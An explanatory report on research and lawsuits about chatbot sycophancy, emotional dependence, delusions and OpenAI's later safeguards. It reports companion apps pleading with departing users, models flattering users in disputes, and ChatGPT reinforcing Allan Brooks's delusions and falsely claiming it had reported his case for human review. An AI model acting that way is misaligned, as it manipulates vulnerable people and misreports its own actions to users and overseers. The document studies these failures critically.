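The results do not simply imply that chatbots should be less warm. Appeal and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth and fell at higher levels. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the researchers' scale, where 0 is Llama's default manner and 1 is the warmest version, so ordinary assistants were already mildly relationship-seeking. Emotional topics also raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with political ones, while warmth raised it by 2.7. Kirk and colleagues use "reliance" to mean wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and acting on its advice, which is milder than emotional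 reliance. Fang and colleagues had found less dependence with personal topics, but participants in their comparison group could talk about anything, including their feelings.

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (August 2025), researchers had a GPT model play a human user on six companion apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After four exchanges, the simulated user said goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In some replies, the chatbot implied that leaving would hurt it. In others, it pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye.

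Because the user was simulated, this part of the research shows how the apps reply, but not whether real people stay longer or are harmed as a result. A developer may not need to know that to write a rule, since anyone can recognise such a reply from a single exchange and users lose nothing of value if the chatbot stops doing it. OpenAI's early guidance against winding down a conversation before the user signs off applies only until the sign-off, which is when these tactics begin.

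### Sycophantic advice

In October 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, on how flattery from a chatbot affects people who ask it about a quarrel. They published an expanded version under the same title in *Science* the following March (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

In the first part of the study, 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done 49% more often than people did, across several sets of questions. One set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly, all from cases where the community had decided that they had. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these. Reddit users are an imperfect standard of right and wrong, but siding with the poster in half of these cases probably does not reflect independent judgement.

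In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. On a 7-point scale, those with the sycophantic model were about one point more convinced afterwards that they were in the right. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a reduction of about 10%. Two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read a single reply, found larger effects, with willingness to make amends falling by 28% and 21%. The effects may have been larger because people are easier to sway about disputes they have not experienced.

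Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Neither a more machine-like style nor an AI label weakened the replies' effect on their judgement. Reminding users that they are talking to software is therefore unlikely to solve this problem.

The "dependence" in the title refers to people's stated willingness to return, measured minutes after one conversation, which is well short of emotional reliance. In the imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply agreed with the community that the user was wrong, so the difference between the groups reflects the effects of both praise and criticism.

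*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues), released in May 2026, reports a set of studies on a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In the main study, the researchers followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. One group talked to the sycophantic version, another to a neutral version that took no side, and a third to a model that challenged them. Participants in these three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters, while a fourth group used no AI.

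By the end, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers had labelled this measure exploratory in advance. People with the sycophantic model did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them, and their emotional well-being was no worse than in the neutral or challenging groups. In a separate check with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic model did not lead participants to blame the other party more than a conversation with the neutral model did. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the criticism in their comparison group.

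Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. Whether they do depends on how the effect is distributed. A drop of 0.19 points could mean that everyone enjoys their friends very slightly less, which few regulators would act on, or that a few people enjoy them much less. The researchers found no larger effects among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI, which suggests that the effect is spread widely. However, the study lasted three weeks and used a model with no memory between conversations, so participants had milder exposure than regular ChatGPT users do.

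Another experiment tested whether letting people choose a model would protect them from sycophancy. After short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, 54.6% of 500 participants wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Offering a choice of personalities, as OpenAI had begun to do, lets people choose a sycophantic one.

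### How common emotional conversations are

In June 2025, Anthropic tried to measure how much people used Claude for emotional reasons. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) used a method similar to OpenAI's. Software called Clio sorted the conversations so that no employee had to read them. The researchers started with 4,459,238 conversations from a random sample of free and Pro accounts and removed those in which people used Claude to write stories or other content. From the rest, they kept those in which someone sought relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or romantic roleplay for emotional reasons.

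That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of the total. Claude pushed back on users in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually on safety grounds such as dangerous dieting. Users' language became slightly more positive between the first three messages and the last three. Anthropic took this as a sign that Claude was not making people feel worse, but admitted that people often begin by describing a problem, so almost any conversation would seem to end more positively.

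Anthropic's figure of 2.9% is a share of conversations. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, 290 emotional ones could come from 290 people who had one each or from 10 people who had 29 each. The percentage is the same either way, but only the second pattern would suggest reliance. Anthropic said it could not study dependency because it did not follow individual users. It also left out extreme usage and the reinforcement of delusions, and its users were all adults on a service that discourages romantic roleplay.

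Emotional use looks much more common as a share of people than as a share of conversations. Of the British participants Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most had used general-purpose assistants. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?*, a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations found that about 6% sought personal advice. That category includes questions about careers and money, so the rise from 2.9% does not show that emotional use doubled.

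In response, Anthropic began working in June 2025 with ThroughLine, a company that specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should reply to struggling users and where it should refer them. Anthropic also said it wanted to discourage emotional dependency, but conceded that it did not yet know what extreme emotional use looked like.

### What a rule could rest on

The evidence is strongest for rules about something visible in a reply. The farewell study alone could justify a developer in forbidding its chatbot to plead with a user who is leaving. The experiments on advice support a rule against taking the user's side in a quarrel by default. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, so a rule could have the model raise the other person's point of view instead.

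There is also a fair case for limiting how much a model claims to have feelings and experiences of its own, since Kirk and colleagues showed that a package of such behaviour increases attachment. However, they varied the jokes, simulated emotion and invented life story together, so their results don't show which of these caused the increase. A developer that removed all three might make its product unpleasant for no benefit.

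None of the studies supports a specific daily time limit. In the OpenAI–MIT trial, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers did not assign usage time, found no threshold and observed very few people who talked for long. They suggested that a chatbot might become more distant as a person uses it more and encourage them to see other people. Their results with the neutral voice give reason to test that idea before adopting it, because a lonely person could experience the change as another rejection.

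A developer also has to decide how to weigh comfort now against a possible loss later, and whose interests matter more when a design helps most lonely users but harms a few. More data would narrow the disagreement but not end it. Someone who believes adults should be free to spend their evenings as they like will choose a different rule from someone who thinks a company should not profit from isolation.

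This research gave developers very little guidance on users who are in crisis or losing touch with reality. Phang and colleagues did not study vulnerable users directly, and trials that average results across a thousand mostly healthy volunteers would not reveal rare, severe harm.

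## Deaths, delusions and lawsuits involving ChatGPT, and the safeguards that followed

The first evidence of rare, severe harm came from individual cases. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues reviewed news articles from April to June 2025 and found 17 detailed accounts of people who had developed delusions while using a chatbot (summarised in Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Some believed they were on a spiritual mission or had uncovered a hidden truth, others thought the AI was conscious or a god, and others thought it loved them. Some had begun by using the chatbot for ordinary practical tasks and became fixated later.

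Journalists pick striking stories, so these cases don't show how common such experiences are. But the users moved gradually from practical use to fixation, which gave developers a reason to look at how conversations change over weeks. The Model Spec's one-message examples did not cover such changes.

### OpenAI's first response

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It called these failures rare but gave no figure. It said OpenAI was developing tools to detect distress and announced two more specific changes.

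The first was a break reminder, which began that day. During a long session, users see a pop-up suggesting that it may be a good time for a break, with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI presented no evidence that the reminders work. They are also triggered by time alone, so a user fixing a spreadsheet gets the same reminder as one whose delusions ChatGPT is reinforcing.

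The second change concerned high-stakes personal decisions. If a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons instead of giving a verdict. This is a sensible default because the model has only the user's account of the relationship. But a model can withhold a verdict and still flatter the user through the considerations it lists. Some users, such as those with a violent partner, need a plain answer, and OpenAI's example does not cover them.

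In the same post, OpenAI said it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, though it did track how often people returned.

### Allan Brooks's transcripts

The most detailed public evidence about one of these conversations comes from Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto. According to a clinical summary by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, he had no psychiatric history. He used ChatGPT to discuss thought experiments and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times.

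Steven Adler, who led safety research and products at OpenAI until late 2024, obtained Brooks's permission to read the complete transcripts of the episode, which began in May 2025 and lasted nearly a month. They run to over a million words. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) recounts that ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet's security. It also told him that signals from his future self proved he could not die, and it urged him to contact American government agencies.

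Adler found that after Brooks saw through the delusion and wanted to report the conversation to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely claimed that it had already done so. When Brooks doubted this, it insisted that it had manually triggered an internal alert, and hours later it told him the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do any of this or see whether the company's software had flagged anything.

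Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, describing severe psychological harm and offering the transcripts. The team replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered about him. After he objected, he received a general message about chatbots' factual errors that advised him to give bad responses a thumbs-down. He saw no sign that anyone able to act on his report had read it.

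Adler also ran the transcripts through safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed. They repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, including for unwavering agreement with Brooks and for telling him how exceptional he was. This suggests that OpenAI could have detected the problem with tools it already had. It does not show how many harmless conversations the classifiers would flag if OpenAI ran them on all users' chats.

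A full transcript is much better evidence than a screenshot because it shows what the user asked, how the model replied and how both changed over time. Brooks's transcript shows the model failing repeatedly when he asked it to check his beliefs. But it can't show whether he would have become deluded without ChatGPT or how many other users had similar conversations.

Both questions are hard to answer from individual cases alone because ChatGPT has so many users. According to a Santa Clara University article on chatbot psychosis, 800 million people use it each week. A failure that affected one in a million of them each week would be rare by most standards but would still affect 800 people. The article also quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them, which is a reason to seek evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements that such failures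 are rare.

The worldwide suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have used it in their last weeks. A list of deaths therefore cannot establish whether ChatGPT raised the total, but it can reveal replies that no developer should accept, whatever caused the death.

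### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT began as his homework assistant but later encouraged him to take his own life and gave him instructions, according to Courthouse News' *'Suicide coach'* (2025).

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes the parents' allegation that OpenAI had extensive records of what the teen's conversations were about. They say the company could have stopped the conversations or sent them for human review, just as it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. If they are right, OpenAI was able to detect the danger but had not decided how to respond.

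OpenAI denies responsibility. The company argued in its formal answer, quoted from NBC News in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, that if anything about ChatGPT can count as a cause, Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of it caused or contributed to the harm. The question of cause is serious, for the reasons above, but the misuse argument is less persuasive as a guide to design. People in crisis are among the least likely to follow the terms of use, and OpenAI had written rules for replying to them.

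The Raines' case is no longer heading to trial on its own. On 3 February, in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. One judge manages their shared evidence and legal questions. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over, which stopped new disputes over evidence and over whether the claims were legally sound.

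On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as an open question. *Raine* appears to have had no trial date or settlement by then.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day the Raines sued. The company had planned to wait until after its next major update, but said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to share more right away. The cases clearly affected the timing but probably had less influence on the plans themselves, some of which OpenAI had outlined three weeks earlier.

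OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, explaining that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, then give a harmful answer many messages later.

One likely cause of this failure is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. After hundreds of messages in which it has played a devoted confidant, it is more likely to continue in that role. ChatGPT also drops parts of very long conversations, so the model may no longer have the message in which the user disclosed a risk. OpenAI did not say how much either factor contributes.

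Dohnány and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other, strengthening harmful beliefs and deepening isolation. For example, a user states a suspicion, the model responds as if it were plausible, and the user returns with a firmer version that the model then builds on. Their computer simulation shows that the loop can work this way, but not how often it happens to real people.

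Longer conversations would carry more risk even if safeguards never weakened. If each reply to a vulnerable user had a 0.1% chance of being seriously harmful, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such reply would be about 1% over 10 replies, 10% over 100 and 63% over 1,000. If the risk rose to 0.5% per reply after the first hundred, the chance over 1,000 replies would be about 99%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate why a model can pass a test of single messages and still produce seriously harmful replies for the people who use it most.

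OpenAI admitted to two other weaknesses. Its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, so ChatGPT failed to block some harmful content. The company had also concentrated on self-harm and neglected other kinds of distress. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might explore the idea with friendly curiosity and so reinforce it. OpenAI promised to update GPT-5 to explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest. Its Model Spec had lacked this kind of guidance on mania in early 2025.

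The post also said that if software detected that a user was planning to harm someone else, a small team reviewed the conversation and could refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

### The later lawsuits

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had already sued the companion app Character.AI, filed seven suits on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. Brooks was among the surviving plaintiffs. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. OpenAI's staff had doubts about the April 2025 update, but this does not prove the allegation, which concerns the model's original release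 a year earlier.

When the lawyers asked the court to coordinate the cases, they listed the features they consider defective: memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Experiments by Kirk and colleagues give some support to the claim that human-like behaviour increases attachment. The lawyers also stated that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, which goes well beyond what those experiments or the case reports can establish.

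The following month, the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and himself in August. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court.

OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to set that second suit aside because of the first. He refused on 13 April 2026. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. The ruling allowed both suits to continue but did not decide either question.

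On the same day, a state judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend had sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fuelled his delusions about her and that he used it to harass her. None of the safeguards that OpenAI announced in August 2025 gave a person in her position a way to request such a lock.

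The number of suits grew quickly in 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 coordinated cases at the start of February, one more than in the judge's written order. By late July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In October, private plaintiffs filed at least five more in San Francisco.

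Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, following a suit by Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were not. That claim depends less than the families' claims do on proving what caused a particular death. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to make users dependent.

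The largest group of lawsuits concerns violence. On 10 February 2026, a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that OpenAI had closed the user's first account in June 2025, after its safety system flagged conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting them.

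| Group of suits | Number | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private suits over suicide, delusion and other harm, mostly in San Francisco | About 24 in July, and at least 5 more in October | Coordinated pretrial work |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, in federal court | 41 | OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss them; a hearing on where to try them is due on 17 December |
| State governments | 9 | Each in its own state's courts |

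These add up to roughly 80, but slightly more than half are over a single shooting, so the total is a poor guide to how many people ChatGPT may have harmed.

OpenAI's defences in the Tumbler Ridge cases could affect the other families' lawsuits. The company argues that the American constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech, that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. If other courts accepted the last argument, much of the product-liability litigation would fail, however bad ChatGPT's replies were.

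The company has also asked the court to keep the user's full chat history sealed, saying that disclosure could harm a police investigation. The provincial government and school district reply that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and they propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. A complaint contains the messages that a plaintiff's lawyers chose, and outsiders could use the full history to check them against the rest, as Adler could with Brooks's chats.

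One October lawsuit uses the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, as evidence. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a day-by-day plan for coming off her medication without a doctor's approval. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family's lawyers contrast the Model Spec's firm rule on copyrighted text with its weaker rule on regulated advice, and argue that medication deserved the same hard limit.

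The contrast is real, but giving the rule on regulated advice a higher level of authority might not have saved her, because ordinary ChatGPT users already could not switch it off under the February 2025 Model Spec. If the allegations are true, the model probably broke a rule that already applied. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model is no longer available. No court has ruled on the family's allegations, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

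### Parental controls

OpenAI promised parental controls on the day the Raine family sued and launched them about a month later, at the end of September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory and voice, but normally cannot read the conversations. If software detects signs that the teenager may be in acute danger, trained staff review the case and can alert the parent.

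Staff review is necessary because even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Suppose that 100 of every million users are at acute risk, and that software catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Of the roughly 5,090 alarms, only 90, or fewer than 2%, would be real. Sending every alarm to a parent would frighten thousands of families and make them likely to ignore the next one. But staff review means that OpenAI employees may read private conversations, most of them from people in no danger.

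Some teenagers are at greater risk if their parents are alerted, for example because their distress comes from a parent's violence or from hiding their sexuality. Others may stop confiding in ChatGPT and tell nobody. Limiting alerts to acute danger and withholding the transcript reduce these risks but don't remove them. Many people will still think an alert is worth the loss of privacy when a 15-year-old's life may be at stake.

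A weakness that is harder to fix is that the controls protect only families who set them up. A parent who does not know that their child confides in ChatGPT has little reason to link accounts, and a teenager can refuse or remove the link. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegations that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life in March 2026, 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them. The remedy would depend on whether his account was linked to a parent's. If it was not, OpenAI had no parent to notify, and if it was, either detection or review failed.

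### Age prediction

Age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out widely in January 2026, makes the safeguards less dependent on parents. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. Accounts classified as belonging to minors automatically get stricter protections. Adults who are misclassified can restore full access by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

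The system therefore has to analyse everyone's behaviour to find the minors, and some adults must give more personal data to correct its mistakes. OpenAI says it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when the two conflict. That priority is defensible, but how much privacy and freedom people lose depends on how often the system misjudges age. It may mistake an adult who stays up late and asks about homework for a teenager, and it may miss a teenager who claims to be 30 and uses ChatGPT during office hours.

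Knowing a user's age also helps only if the model then behaves differently. Habib's parents allege that ChatGPT knew their son was 15, and if so, a better estimate of his age would not have helped.

### Trusted Contact

Adults had no equivalent of the parental alert until May 2026, when OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact. The company had first raised the idea in its post of 26 August 2025. A user who opts in names someone for OpenAI to notify. Software flags signs of serious risk, human reviewers check them, and the contact then receives an alert without a transcript.

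Trusted Contact is easier to justify than an alert to the police or to a relative the user did not pick, because users choose both whether to take part and whom to name. But an alert still tells a friend something very private, that the user may be in danger. And because the friend cannot see the conversation, they have little idea of what is wrong or what to say.

Relying on users to enrol themselves is a bigger problem here than with parental controls, because nobody else can enrol an adult. People with no one to name cannot use the feature, and they may be among those who depend on ChatGPT most. Someone who already believes that only ChatGPT understands them is unlikely to sign up. But people can enrol while they are well, much as some patients with recurring illness agree in advance on whom a doctor should call. That works only if OpenAI invites users to enrol before a crisis, and a first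 episode may come without warning.

The software may miss even people who have enrolled. A detector built around suicidal intent would probably have missed both Brooks, who thought he was saving the world, and Wan, who thought she was following a plan to reduce her medication. In Soelberg's case, the choice of contact could have been the problem, because he might have named his mother, whom he had come to fear.

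## Clinicians' judgements and the retraining of late 2025

Transcripts and lawsuits can expose a terrible reply, but they rarely show what the model should have written instead. OpenAI asked clinicians for that guidance. More than 170 of them helped retrain a version of GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, describes the work and the results.

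### How clinical opinion became training

OpenAI's process has five steps. The company identifies the kinds of harm that could occur, then measures them using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside mental-health and safety experts review its definitions and policies. OpenAI then retrains the model and changes the product, and measures again to see whether the changes worked.

The clinicians joined at the third step, after OpenAI had drafted its definition of the problem. They could correct that draft but probably had less influence over which problems it covered.

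OpenAI defines sensitive conversations, and the desired and undesired responses to them, in internal guides called taxonomies. It uses these guides to train the model and to score it. One covers psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations) and mania, along with milder signs such as an isolated delusion. Another covers suicide and self-harm, including signs that are a warning only in combination. The last covers emotional reliance and distinguishes it from healthy use.

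OpenAI has no separate taxonomy for depression because it considered that its work on suicide already covered the most acute form. The three taxonomies therefore don't cover users who are depressed but neither suicidal nor attached to the chatbot. OpenAI's descriptions of them don't mention eating disorders either.

The clinicians belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. Each of the 170 or more who took part did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating responses from different models for safety, or giving general guidance. The total is therefore little guide to how much work each of them did. Developers can use both ideal responses and ratings directly in training, and can also use ratings to check the finished model.

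OpenAI's examples of how to answer affection show the change in style. In February 2025, the approved reply to a user who called the assistant their favourite AI was to thank them and say it looked forward to many more conversations. In OpenAI's October example, a user says they would rather talk to AIs than to real people. The retrained model also thanks the user, but says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It mentions what other people can offer, then asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

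The October user gives more cause for concern, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, the newer reply, unlike the older one, gives the user a reason to seek out other people. The closing question could help someone work out why they avoid company, but it also keeps them chatting.

### What the October results measured

OpenAI tested the new model in three ways. Clinicians rated responses to difficult conversations, software scored responses to more than 1,000 such conversations in each area, and the company estimated how responses had changed in real conversations with ChatGPT.

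| Area | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses since GPT-4o | Software: compliant responses, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | Production traffic: estimated fall in undesired responses since August GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 39% (n=677) | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (n=630) | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (n=507) | 50% to 97% | About 80% |

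All nine results show improvement, but the columns are not comparable. The clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o, which is older than the August GPT-5 used in the other columns. The clinicians and the software assessed deliberately difficult conversations, whereas production traffic is mostly ordinary. The software column gives the share of good responses, while the others give the relative fall in bad ones.

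Converting the software scores to percentage reductions in undesired responses removes that last difference. For psychosis and mania, undesired responses fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The reductions were 61% for suicide and self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The software scores therefore show the smallest improvement on suicide and self-harm, where the clinicians found the largest. Perhaps the August model had already improved on GPT-4o in that area, so there was less to improve.

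Chance may also explain part of the pattern. If each model produced half of the 677 responses on psychosis and mania, and clinicians objected to 40% of GPT-4o's, the 95% confidence interval for the 39% reduction would run from about 23% to 51%. OpenAI did not publish confidence intervals. It also did not publish how often clinicians judged GPT-4o's responses undesired, so a 39% reduction could mean a fall from 10 in 100 hard cases to 6, or from 80 in 100 to 49.

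The jump from 27% to 92% partly reflects the choice of conversations. In a separate safety report, OpenAI explains that it built the tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. If two equally good models each failed one conversation in ten at random, a test made only from the first model's failures would score the first at 0% and the second at 90%. Real models' failures overlap more than that, and the clinicians' judgements and the production data both support a genuine improvement, but the jump exaggerates its size.

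In the safety report, OpenAI also describes these scores more modestly, as the share of responses in which a language model found no disallowed content. That share rose from 27.3% to 92.6% for psychosis and mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance. In the public post, the company rounds these figures and presents them as compliance with desired behaviour, although a response can avoid everything the policy forbids and still be unhelpful. For self-harm, the report includes two tests, on which scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%. Neither matches the post's rise from 77% to 91%, which presumably comes from another set of conversations.

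Even the production figures do not separate the effect of the retraining from that of other changes. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall in the self-harm figure to both the new model and additional safeguards, and it had also begun rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

The company tested for the weakness it had admitted in August, that safeguards can fail as a conversation gets longer. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail them.

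### Counting rare conversations

OpenAI also estimated what share of people have such conversations. The table applies its percentages to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

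These are not diagnoses, and they do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. One person can show several signs, so adding the rows would overstate the total.

The shares of messages are smaller, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania, 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. A single flagged message counts a user for the week, however many others they sent. The suicide figures also use different definitions, because only the message count includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

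The false alarms that make staff review necessary for parental alerts also distort these estimates. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector has 99% sensitivity (it catches 99% of real cases) and 99% specificity (it correctly clears 99% of everyone else). Among a million users:

- 700 are real cases, and the detector flags about 690 of them.
- 999,300 are not, and it wrongly flags about 9,990 of them.
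- It flags about 10,700 people in total, of whom only 6.5% are real cases.

Counting every flagged user would put prevalence at 1.07%, about fifteen times too high. A researcher can correct for this by subtracting the expected false alarms, but must know the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate were 0.95% and the researcher assumed 1%, the corrected estimate would be about 0.02% instead of 0.07%, missing nearly three-quarters of the cases.

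OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases and that its estimates may change materially. The 65% and 80% cuts are somewhat more reliable than the headcounts, because if the detector made the same mistakes before and after the update, some of them cancel out in the comparison.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Clinicians rating the same response agreed on whether it was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI called this fair reliability. Platformer pointed out that the clinicians disagreed as much as 29% of the time.

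Raw agreement also overstates consensus, because people can agree by luck. Two clinicians who tossed coins would agree on half the responses. If each approved 80% of responses without reading them, they would agree on 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa depends heavily on how the verdicts split, which OpenAI did not publish.

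| Raw agreement | Kappa if verdicts split 50–50 | Kappa if 80% go one way |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 74% | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 77% | 0.54 | 0.28 |

Low agreement between clinicians does not necessarily undermine the finding that the new model was better, because random errors in their judgements make an improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose 40% of GPT-4o's responses and 10% of the new model's were truly undesired, a 75% reduction. If each clinician misjudged 15% of responses at random, two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, close to what OpenAI found. They would report undesired rates of 43% and 22%, a reduction of only 49%.

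Clinicians could also disagree on principle about one of OpenAI's own examples. In it, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The model sympathises, then states that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offers grounding exercises, attributes the experience to stress, and suggests talking to a mental-health professional, a friend or relative, or a doctor if the thoughts keep frightening the user. It also mentions a crisis line.

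One psychiatrist might approve, because the reply contradicts the belief without ridicule. Another might object that a belief in inserted thoughts is a well-known symptom of psychosis and calls for prompt assessment, which the reply makes sound optional. Because both have read the reply correctly, hiring more raters would not settle the question, and someone has to choose which view the model will follow.

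It is also unclear what a chatbot should do beyond replying well. Platformer notes that users can easily ignore a hotline number or a suggested break. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newsletter that the company was exploring easier ways to reach a professional or an emergency contact. Trusted Contact, launched seven months later, is one version of that idea.

### Later tests and the 2026 expert benchmark

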